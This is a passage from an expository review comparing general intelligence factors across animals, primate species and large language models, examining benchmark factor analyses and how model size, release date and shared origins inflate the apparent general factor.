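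Laboratory tests avoid uneven reporting but may suit some species better than others. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in 1982 that differences in eyesight, dexterity, appetite or fear could look like differences in intelligence. Burkart and colleagues answer that reversal learning is less vulnerable to this problem, because every animal must learn the original rule to the same standard before researchers reverse it. Reversal learning was also the task most closely tied to Deaner and colleagues' *G*. Locurto, another commentator, replies that researchers would have to repeat such tests with sights, smells and textures to be sure, and are unlikely to do so much work.

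The best evidence against both objections is that laboratory tests and reports from the wild agree, even though uneven observation can distort only the reports and unfamiliar apparatus only the tests. A physical trait that helps in both settings could still distort both. Shuker and colleagues suggest sharp stereoscopic vision and skilful hands, which are found together across primates and go with larger brains. They also point out that the parts of a species' way of life vary together. Leaf-eating primates, for example, generally live in smaller groups, range less widely and use tools less than primates with a more varied diet. The scores would therefore correlate even if each species had a separate mental adaptation for each part of its way of life.

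### Related species are not independent

Suppose two ancestral primate species happened to differ in both tool use and social learning, and each recently gave rise to ten species that have barely changed. The twenty living species would show a strong correlation between the two behaviours, but all of it would come from the differences between the two ancestors.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts (1985) deals with this repetition. It requires a family tree with known branch lengths. At each fork, the analyst subtracts the scores on one side from those on the other, then divides the difference by the square root of the two branches' combined length, because lineages that separated long ago have had more time to diverge. The analyst then correlates these differences instead of the species' own scores. Twenty species give nineteen differences, only one of which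 reflects the original split.

When Fernandes and colleagues applied the method to their 69 species, the new loadings correlated at 0.95 with the old ones. Shared ancestry therefore does not explain the pattern of loadings, although the factor could have become weaker without changing that pattern. There was also less repetition to remove than one might expect, because related species resembled each other less on all five behaviours than they would if the behaviours had drifted at random along the evolutionary tree. Noisy counts could be part of the reason for this weak resemblance.

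Independent contrasts cannot remove the effect of a cause that acts repeatedly in evolution. If every shift from eating leaves to eating fruit led to larger groups and more tool use, differences in group size and tool use at the forks in the evolutionary tree would be correlated, just as the two traits are across species.

Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that natural selection has acted mainly on *G*, because behaviours with higher loadings differ more between species and have evolved faster. Each of these comparisons has only five data points, one per behaviour, but the significance tests use a sample size of 69. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant. The correlation between loadings and differences between species meets this threshold (0.985), but the one between loadings and rates of evolution across all primates does not (0.81). Even the larger correlation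 could also arise from how often observers record each behaviour. Counts of a rarely recorded behaviour will vary little between species and will be noisy, and noise lowers a loading.

### Why a factor between species need not exist within them

In the made-up scores below, each pair of numbers is one animal's result on two tests.

| Species | Factor between species only | Factor within species only |
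|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (0, 3), (1, 4), (3, 6), (4, 7) |
| Q | (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4), (6, 6) | (3, 0), (4, 1), (6, 3), (7, 4) |
| R | (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9) | (6, 3), (7, 4), (9, 6), (10, 7) |
| Correlation between species averages | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation within each species | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation across all twelve animals | 0.86 | 0.40 |

In the middle column, the species averages on the two tests are perfectly correlated, but within a species, an animal's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. In the right-hand column, both tests rank the members of each species in the same order, but the species averages are unrelated. Pooling all twelve animals gives a positive correlation in both cases, so a mixed sample cannot show whether the factor reflects differences between species or within them.

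Most real samples of mixed species have shown no general factor. Amici and colleagues found none in their seven species, and Herrmann and Call (2012) found none in 23 great apes from four species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores hides it. Averaging across individuals removes much of this noise. In one memory experiment, marmosets and squirrel monkeys followed the standard forgetting curve as groups, although several individuals did not. Specialised habits may also mask *G* when the species are close in general ability. For instance, chimpanzees and orangutans are more inclined to extract hidden food than gorillas and bonobos.

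A wide range of species has the opposite effect. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes will give a larger variance share than the same number of species from one genus, just as adding one very low-scoring child raised the share in the five-child example. The figure of about 60% for primate species, compared with around 40% for people, therefore does not mean that the abilities of primate species are more unified.

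*G* and *g* may also have different causes. In their commentary, Arden and Zietsch propose that harmful mutations, which tend to damage several abilities at once, produce *g* within a species. They say such mutations could not explain *G*, which might instead come from differences in brain size or wiring. Brain size seems to matter more for differences in intelligence between species than within them. Matzel and Sauce cite an estimate that it explains only about 8% of the variation in intelligence among people.

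Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues argue in another commentary that *g* and *G* are "likely one and the same". They compared children with chimpanzees on the same battery and found that the children's lead was larger on tasks with higher *g* loadings. The correlation came close to 1 only after they removed the tasks on which children's scores varied least, leaving only three tasks. With three data points, two unrelated variables will correlate above 0.95 about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence.

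### When a factor counts as general intelligence

Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence as reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility, and accept that a factor alone does not establish either. They want researchers to first rule out artefacts by using large samples and varied tasks, repeating the result in new animals, and measuring motivation and anxiety. They also advise against tasks that some animals may have practised until performance became automatic, and give tool use as the main example in primates. This counts against the species-level studies, because tool use has the highest loading in Fernandes and colleagues' analysis.

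The remaining criteria require evidence from outside the test battery. Several involve executive functions, which are mental controls such as working memory, resisting impulses and switching between rules. The table summarizes what Burkart and colleagues reported in 2017.

| Question | Rodents (*g*) | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Does the factor correlate with separate measures of executive functions? | Yes | Yes for *G*, untested for *g* |
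| Does training executive functions raise *g*? | Yes | Untested |
| Does the factor correlate with brain size? | Yes | Yes for *G*, untested for *g* |
| Is there evidence that selection has favoured it? | Untested | Yes for *G* |
| Does it predict whether animals transfer a solution to a new domain? | Untested | Untested |
| Does *g* predict performance on very difficult tasks? | Yes | Untested |
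| Does *g* predict success in life? | Untested | Untested |

The evidence on executive functions in primates comes from a comparison of 11 species. After correction for shared ancestry, a self-control score from a separate set of experiments accounted for 66% of the variance in Deaner and colleagues' *G*. This evidence is weakened by an overlap in tasks, since one of the two self-control tasks was a detour task and Deaner and colleagues' battery also included detours. The entry on selection depends largely on Fernandes and colleagues' comparisons of five behaviours.

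Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits general abilities better than a mind made only of modules, meaning specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem. If modules evolved independently, they argue, each species would have its own mixture, and no stable *G* would appear. Ramus replies that modules share genes and features of the brain, so a genetic change that separates two species will usually affect several abilities in the same direction. *G* could then appear even in entirely modular minds. This reply succeeds against the argument from *G* alone, which makes the outside evidence very important. Huber adds that experiments giving the same tasks to several species have not clearly found *G*, and that the positive results depend on pooling data gathered in different ways.

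*G* is a good summary of how primate species differ, at least on the behaviours researchers have counted and tested. Researchers don't yet know whether it reflects one ability. The case for such an ability within a species is stronger in mice, where researchers have run more of the outside checks.

### Which level resembles AI models

A table of AI benchmark scores usually has one row per model, and the models come from different developers and generations. They differ in size, internal design, training data and training methods, much as species differ in their brains and senses. The general capability factor is therefore more analogous to *G* than to *g*. The closest equivalent to individuals of one species would be repeated training runs of a single design, which differ only by chance, for example in the network's random starting values and the order of its training data.

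Comparing models is only partly like comparing species, because a species' score summarises many animals, while a model's score comes from one trained network. However, a benchmark with hundreds of questions measures that network much more reliably than a few trials can measure a monkey. Developers also build some models from others, so shared ancestry complicates comparisons between models as it does between species.

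If the analogy holds, the size of the factor in models should be compared with that of the factor found across species, not with human *g*. A sample that includes both small, old models and the newest large ones resembles a sample of species ranging from lemurs to apes, in which one dimension accounts for more than 60% of total variance. A similar share among models would be unsurprising and would not show that their abilities are more unified than those of people.

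A strong general factor between models also does not show whether there is one among training runs of the same design. A run that is unusually good at mathematics might be no better than the others at translation. To find out, researchers would need to train one design many times and correlate scores on different tasks across the runs. If the runs differed only slightly, a real factor could be as hard to detect as *g* is in a sample of 20 pigeons.

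## Factor analyses of language model benchmark scores

Factor analysis is easy to apply to language models, with each model treated as a subject and each benchmark as a test. Most of the scores come from public leaderboards, which run the same benchmarks on many models under the same conditions. Since 2023, nearly every study has found positive correlations between capability benchmarks, usually stronger than those between human mental tests. The studies find between one and eight factors, but much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers did the analysis.

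### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They dropped seven of its 34 tasks, for reasons such as too many models having no score. The other 27 included solving mathematics problems, summarising news articles, answering questions about a passage and predicting the next word of a text.

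The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, though a few were slightly negative. Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which looks for the point after which adding more factors doesn't improve the fit by much. This gave three factors, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of total variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text), and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

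The data also contain a general factor. The 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that the first component explains about 58% of total variance. With this many models, unrelated tasks would give about 14% by chance. The three factors are also correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. A general factor above all three would be almost identical to comprehension, because comprehension's squared loading on it would be 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or 1.00.

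Reasoning and language modelling may appear as separate factors because of a few unusual models. Two large OpenAI models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. One small OpenAI model scored −4.00 on the language modelling factor and accounts for 56% of the variance in those scores. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their factor model fit the data poorly, and they ran a Bayesian analysis as a check. That analysis also found three factors, but it used the same 29 language models, so it cannot show whether the factors would appear without the unusual ones.

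*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of total variance. The data covered 1,232 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for openly available models. Ilić started with 60 tests, 57 of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from law to virology. Ilić then dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models did no better than guessing. That left 22 tests by the paper's count, although its list of factor loadings has 23. All but three of the remaining tests came from MMLU.

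The average correlation was 0.84. Parallel analysis retained two factors, but they correlated at 0.80, and only TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, loaded mainly on the second. Ilić therefore kept only one factor. A separate analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, gave the same average correlation and the same share of variance.

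Ilić also checked whether different batteries rank the models in the same order. Ilić drew 20 of the 60 tests at random, split them into two batteries of ten and correlated the models' factor scores on the two batteries. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99, which matches the figure for human *g*. But the human figure comes from diverse batteries, and 95% of the tests in this pool were MMLU exams in the same format.

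### Why 85% became 66%

The published version was much stricter. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and removed those too similar to others, which left 591. They also merged many of the MMLU exams, such as medical genetics, clinical knowledge, human aging and human sexuality, which became one health score. With added mathematics and reading tests, the battery had twelve scores, three for each of four domains that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73.

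Ilić and Gignac expected a hierarchical model to fit, with the four domains in the middle and a general factor at the top, but it produced negative variances for two domains, which are impossible. Parallel analysis retained one factor, but a one-factor model fit poorly and a two-factor model was little better. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor, which combined knowledge with reading. They also allowed three pairs of tests to share variance that the factors didn't explain, such as the exams in European and US history, which correlated at 0.97. The general factor in this model accounted for 65.6% of total variance. They chose the model after others had failed on the same data, so it still needs testing on new language models.

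Roughly half of the fall from 85% to 66% comes from the new sample and battery, in which the models looked less unified. By the variance-share formula, twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73 give a first component with about 75% of total variance. The remaining fall, from about 75% to 66%, arises because a bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to the group factor.

Ilić and Gignac compare their average correlation of 0.73 for models with a human average of 0.45 to 0.50, which is well above the 0.30 that Procopio and colleagues give. Some of the gap between models and people arises because the models' scores are more reliable. A benchmark can have hundreds of questions, and a model does not get tired, so the median reliability of the twelve scores was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac suggest a reliability between 0.75 and 0.88 for human subtests. Correcting for reliability raises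 the human average to between 0.51 and 0.67, and the models' average only to 0.75.

The battery was also narrower than a good human test battery, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. A fairer comparison is with the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of IQ tests, which correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac point out that this is still below the models' 0.73. But the same correction for reliability raises the human correlations to between 0.63 and 0.80, a range that includes the models' figure. Much of the difference between models and people could therefore arise because the models' tests were reliable and mostly verbal.

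### Epoch AI's second component

The early leaderboards mostly used short questions with fixed answers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3, uses a wider range of benchmarks, including ones that require a model to repair software, operate a computer or interpret video. It uses the same scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number per model.

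Few models have taken every benchmark, and principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It then filled the gaps by nearest-neighbour imputation. For each missing score, the program finds the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averages their scores on the missing one, giving more weight to closer neighbours. Before this step, each score *p* between 0 and 1 becomes a logit:

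logit = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts slightly more than one from 50% to 90%.

The first component accounts for about half of the total variance, and all of its weights are positive. Parallel analysis gives borderline support for the second. Its largest positive weights are on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) or operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). Its largest negative weights are on two visual benchmarks (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". A model's score on this component describes its relative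 strengths and weaknesses, not its overall level, because the component is uncorrelated with the first by construction.

Imputation could have made this component look either weaker or stronger than it is. An imputed score is typical of similar models, so it leaves out any unusual strength the model would have shown, and this would make the component look weaker. However, a Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably often other Claude models. Imputation could then copy a pattern from the few Claude models tested on a benchmark to the many that weren't, making the component look stronger.

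Missing scores may also help explain why the first component is fairly small. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found median correlations between benchmarks of 0.68 and 0.79, depending on whether the two benchmarks were in the same category. With correlations that high, the first component would explain around 70% or more of the total variance. But each correlation is based on relatively few models, and the set of benchmarks may differ between the two analyses.

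The contrast between agentic work and mathematics has appeared again since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate Epoch indices for the two areas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for a dimension. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) provides more evidence, because its rebuilt version of the index also separates agentic capabilities from fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and older question-answering benchmarks. However, four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, so the details of the four axes are uncertain.

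### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found the most factors, extracting eight from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They call these factors skills, and they include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format often fell under different skills. For example, two question-answering benchmarks did so because one depends on finding evidence in a document and the other on reasoning about science.

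Some of the eight factors are much better supported than others. Nine language-understanding tasks load at 0.78 or more on the first factor. The strongest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is only 0.38, and two of its four main tasks load negatively.

Maimon and colleagues found much the same eight factors when they removed 30% of the models at random, or any single task. Extracting six or seven factors merged some skills, and extracting nine or ten added redundant ones. These checks support the eight factors as a description of this table. They do not test whether a general factor is common to all the tasks, and the method would have hidden such a factor if there were one.

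The reason is a step called rotation. Once researchers have chosen how many factors to keep, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and they use rotation to choose the set that is easiest to interpret. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, gives each one a few high loadings and many low ones. A made-up battery of two mathematics tests and two language tests shows the effect.

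| Test | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Varimax factor 1 | Varimax factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Each language test | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Share of total variance | 64% | 9% | 36.5% | 36.5% |

The unrotated and rotated solutions both give a correlation of 0.73 between tests of the same kind and 0.55 between tests of different kinds. Rotation replaces a large general factor and a small contrast between mathematics and language with two equal and apparently independent skills. The moderate loadings of 0.35 are the only remaining sign of the general factor. A report of eight uncorrelated factors is therefore compatible with a strong positive manifold.

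One comparison by Maimon and colleagues is tentative evidence of a useful general dimension. They compared their results for 13 models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these ratings. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute the difference to a small group of tasks that match what the website's users reward.

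### Why the number of factors varies

The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with a variance above 1, with a rule that keeps enough factors to reach 85% of the variance. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, random matrix theory predicts that about 18 components would pass Kaiser's rule by chance. The 85% rule includes no comparison with chance.

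Even on the same data, two reasonable rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 models and model settings on twelve benchmarks and found that the first component accounts for 79.4% of total variance. Parallel analysis gave one factor, but the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs better fit against the number of parameters, gave four.

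Zhu prefers the one-factor answer from parallel analysis, but that method is probably too strict here. It rejected the second component because its variance of 0.91 was below the threshold of 1.57. But the first component accounts for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, so the other eleven average 0.22 each, and the second is four times that size. This looks like what Dobriban and Owen call shadowing, in which a giant factor hides smaller ones. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after removing the effect of release date, one covered tool use and work-like tasks, another academic knowledge, and the third difficult physics. The physics factor still correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two.

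The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found one factor, which explained 81.5% of the total variance. Such a high share is less surprising when every test measures creativity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly, and parallel analysis retained three factors.

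Scores on the safety benchmarks do not all correlate positively. Some of these benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard penalises strict refusal. A model that refuses readily does well on the first kind and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so the scores correlate negatively. Testing language models therefore does not automatically produce positive correlations, and those among capability benchmarks are a finding about capabilities.

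The questions within a single benchmark may also require different abilities, which factor analyses of total scores cannot separate. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 introduced a method in *BenchMIRT* that analyses benchmarks question by question.

The range of models has a more predictable effect, since a narrower range lowers the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that general ability accounts for 80% of the variance on every benchmark, so that each pair correlates at 0.8. If a researcher then selects models with half the standard deviation in general ability, the variance due to general ability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, while the variance specific to each benchmark stays at 0.20. The correlation falls to 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. With ten benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance falls from 82% to 55%, although no individual model has changed.

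This probably helps explain why Ilić found one factor and Maimon and colleagues found eight. Ilić's models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network and a rough measure of its size. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample ranged only from 2 to 27 billion. Developers had also trained some of those models on datasets in the battery. The T0 models, for instance, came near the top on document reading after training on several of the datasets that define that factor. Such specialised training creates differences between models that have little to do with general ability.

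### Animals, people and models compared

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in 156 models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that accounts for 95.25%, from 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models, but its data table has the tasks as rows and the models as columns. The component therefore shows that tasks which are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. The comparison table below omits this result because it does not show whether a model that is good at one task is good at the rest.

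Variance shares are for the first principal component unless marked otherwise. Where a study doesn't report an average correlation, the correlation given here comes from its variance share or loadings. For Burnell and colleagues, the variance share comes from the average correlation.

| Subjects | Number | Tests | Average correlation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, diverse batteries | over 400 studies | varies | 0.30–0.50 | 40–50% |
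| Laboratory mice | several samples | 5 | at most 0.23–0.29 | 38–43% |
| Dogs | 129 | 5 | at most 0.29 | 43% |
| Tamarins | 22 | 11 | 0.12 | 13% (factor) |
| Pheasants | 31 | 9 | 0.03 | 24% |
| Primate species | 69 | 5 | about 0.6 | 62% (factor) |
| Models, Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | about 58% |
| Models, Ilić | 1,232 | 22 or 23 | 0.84 | 85% (factor) |
| Models, Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% (bifactor) |
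| Models, Epoch AI | not given | at most 39 | at most about 0.5 | about 50% |
| Models, Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not given | not given |
| Models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% (factor) |
| Models, Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Models, creative tasks only | 83 | 6 | at most 0.78 | 81.5% |
| Models, safety benchmarks only | 134 | 8 | some negative | 47% (factor) |

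The average correlation is the better column to compare because it does not depend on the number of tests in the battery. The 66% from Ilić and Gignac is the most misleading share in the table. It comes from a bifactor model, and an ordinary first component would explain about 75% of the variance, so the figure is less comparable to the 62% for primate species than it looks. Epoch AI's 50% depends on imputed scores. The creative and safety batteries each cover one kind of behaviour, so neither is comparable to a broad test of ability.

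The rows for people, mice, dogs, tamarins and pheasants each describe individuals of one species, so they can be compared if one allows for noise in the animal tests. The rows for models are best compared with the row for primate species, and models are not unusual in that comparison. Their average correlations on broad batteries mostly fall between 0.56 and 0.79, against about 0.6 for primates. The primate figure is based on counts of reported behaviour, which are much less reliable than benchmarks. If each count had a reliability of 0.8, the primate correlation would be 0.75 after correcting for measurement error.

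The rows for models are also less independent than they look. Both of Ilić's main samples came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, as did the 4,576 models in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and the data in *AI Cartography* (2026). Zhu's models and the sample of 156 came from another leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. These studies therefore agree partly because their models and benchmarks overlap.

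## How much of the factor reflects model size, release date and shared origins

A single leaderboard may include a model with under 1 billion parameters and one with more than 140 billion, and some samples include models released six years apart. Larger and newer models usually do better on every benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks correlate.

Children of mixed ages would produce the same pattern. Suppose a researcher measures vocabulary, arithmetic, running speed, grip strength and shoe size in children aged 5 to 15. Each measure correlates with age at 0.8, but the measures are unrelated among children of the same age. In the whole group, any two measures will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the first component will account for 71% of total variance. That is more than human *g* accounts for, even though some of the measures, such as shoe size, do not test mental ability.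 IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing each child with others of the same age.

If age explains the same share *s* of the variance on every test, then

whole-group correlation = *s* + (1 − *s*) × same-age correlation

In the example, *s* is 0.64 and the same-age correlation is 0. The formula also works for AI models, with size or release date in place of age. It shows that adjusting for size or date may lower the correlations only slightly, even when that factor contributed a lot to them. The adjustment reduces each test's variance as well as the variance the tests share, so the adjusted scores can still correlate strongly.

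### Removing the effect of size

Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for size in 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice problems that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each task, Kearns first fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, *n*:

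expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(log *n* − *b*)))

Here *c* is the score from guessing, such as 0.5 when there are two options. *b* sets the size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that size. Kearns then subtracted the expected score from the actual one and correlated the differences across tasks. Fernandes and colleagues used much the same method to correct for research effort in primates.

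Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After the adjustment, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The first component's variance fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 tasks.

By the formula above, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that size explains about 31% of the variance on a typical task, near the middle of the range Kearns found. Size therefore contributes 0.31 of the original 0.64, or about half. The rest comes from whatever else makes a model better or worse than others of its size across most tasks.

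Kearns argues that the general factor is illusory and is a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of common variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences each factor directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominated in this analysis, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of common variance.

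The change to an S-shaped curve seems to explain this result, because the same thing happened when Kearns kept that curve but left model size out. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. When Kearns included size, it explained between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three largest factors, so they probably still correlate with one another.

A separate experiment in the thesis is good evidence that the factor reflects more than size. Kearns left out one task at a time and summarised each model's scores on the other 18 in five numbers, using either principal components or Kearns's own factors. Kearns then used these numbers, or size alone, to predict scores on the missing task, fitting the predictions on the lower-scoring four-fifths of models and testing them on the top fifth. Size alone did worse on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 3.56, against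 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's factors. If scores on the other tasks reflected only a model's size, they should not have predicted better than the parameter count.

Estimates of how closely the factor follows model size vary between samples. Kearns notes that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor, which is nearly identical to the general factor in their data, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size explained 49% of its variance. Ilić and Gignac put the figure for their general factor at 25%. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale because it leaves out the amount and quality of a model's training text, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between cheap and expensive models.

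### Six possible structures

Hardy and colleagues, in *AI Cartography*, analysed 4,287 models from the same leaderboard question by question. The questions came from six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, a broad knowledge test, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, following instructions, and reasoning about long stories. Analysing all of the roughly 20,000 questions together was impractical, so they drew small random sets of questions from every benchmark, compared six possible structures on each set, and combined the results of 400 draws.

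The table gives two of their measures. Fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 when a structure reproduces the correlations perfectly. Researchers usually want at least 0.95. Prediction is the chance that the structure assigns a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one in data not used to fit it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Structure | Fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
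| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical, with a general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.89 | 0.77 |

There is strong evidence that the benchmarks share something, because unrelated factors fit the correlations very badly. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it combines good prediction with fairly good fit, but its advantage over the hierarchical model is small and comes partly from flexibility. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the bifactor model's fit fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the 0.76 of a single factor. Nearly half of its advantage over a single factor therefore does not depend on which benchmark a question belongs to. Hardy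 and colleagues also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has checked whether they do so for language models.

Size affected scores mostly through the general factor. Hardy and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. This estimate adjusts for who uploaded each model and how they had trained it. Among the six benchmark factors, only the one for broad knowledge rose much with size (0.52). The other five changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models in this sample were therefore better at graduate-level science mainly because they scored higher on the general factor.

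### Thousands of entries from a few base models

Many models on the leaderboard are not independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues point out that many are modified copies of a small number of base models. Some are fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing model further. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models, or quantised versions, which store the same parameters less precisely. The 4,287 models belong to only 54 families, an average of 79 per family.

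Models with the same design can have separate origins. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models that share the design of Llama-7B and traces them to six models trained from scratch. Some are fine-tunes of other fine-tunes. The mathematics model Llemma, for example, comes from Code Llama, which comes from Llama 2.

Like closely related species, these copies make a sample look more informative than it is, and the correlations mostly describe the families with the most entries. *PhyloLM* (2024) built family trees of language models using a distance measure from genetics, adapted to compare how models continue the same texts. The distances predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores between models, including models from families left out when fitting the predictor. Ancestry may account for less than that, because two very capable models often continue a text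 in similar ways whatever their origins.

Copies of the same model can make a factor that arises by chance look larger. With 4,395 independent models and 19 unrelated tasks, the random-matrix formula gives a first component with about 6% of total variance. If the models in each family were identical, there would be only 54 distinct models, and the figure would be about 13%. Parallel analysis would not correct for this, because it shuffles the copies as if they were separate models. But 13% is still far below the 62% in Kearns's data, so duplication makes the size of the factor less certain but does not explain why there is one.

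Researchers could also apply Felsenstein's independent contrasts to language models by comparing each fine-tune with its base model. Merged models would complicate this because they have several parents and so do not fit on a branching tree. Ilić and Gignac took the simpler approach of removing near-duplicates, and the average correlation was still 0.73.

### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer studied fewer models over a longer period. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro. More than half the scores are missing, because early models were never tested on recent benchmarks and developers stopped reporting old ones. The main analysis therefore uses only the 19 models with scores on all five of its benchmarks. These test general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics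 (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of total variance, with nearly equal weights on the five benchmarks.

The paper reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. The 28 correlations come from a different set of eight benchmarks, and the main analysis uses five, which form ten pairs. All the correlations in each set are positive, though in the set of six, programming and a harder version of the general knowledge test correlate at only 0.04. Only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks, and among them the first component accounts for 62% of total variance.

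To adjust for release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations between the adjusted scores were still positive, averaging 0.71. The first component accounted for 77% of total variance and easily passed parallel analysis. Zhu's date adjustment lowered the general factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no change.

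Release date had a larger effect than the fall from 90% to 77% would imply. Krakauer compares the adjusted average correlation of 0.71 with a raw average of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from the set of eight benchmarks. By the variance-share formula, a 90% share with five benchmarks implies a raw average of about 0.88. For the adjustment to lower that to 0.71, date must explain about 57% of the variance on a typical benchmark and contribute about two-thirds of the original correlation. The 77% is a share of the remaining 43% of variance, or about 33% of the original variance.

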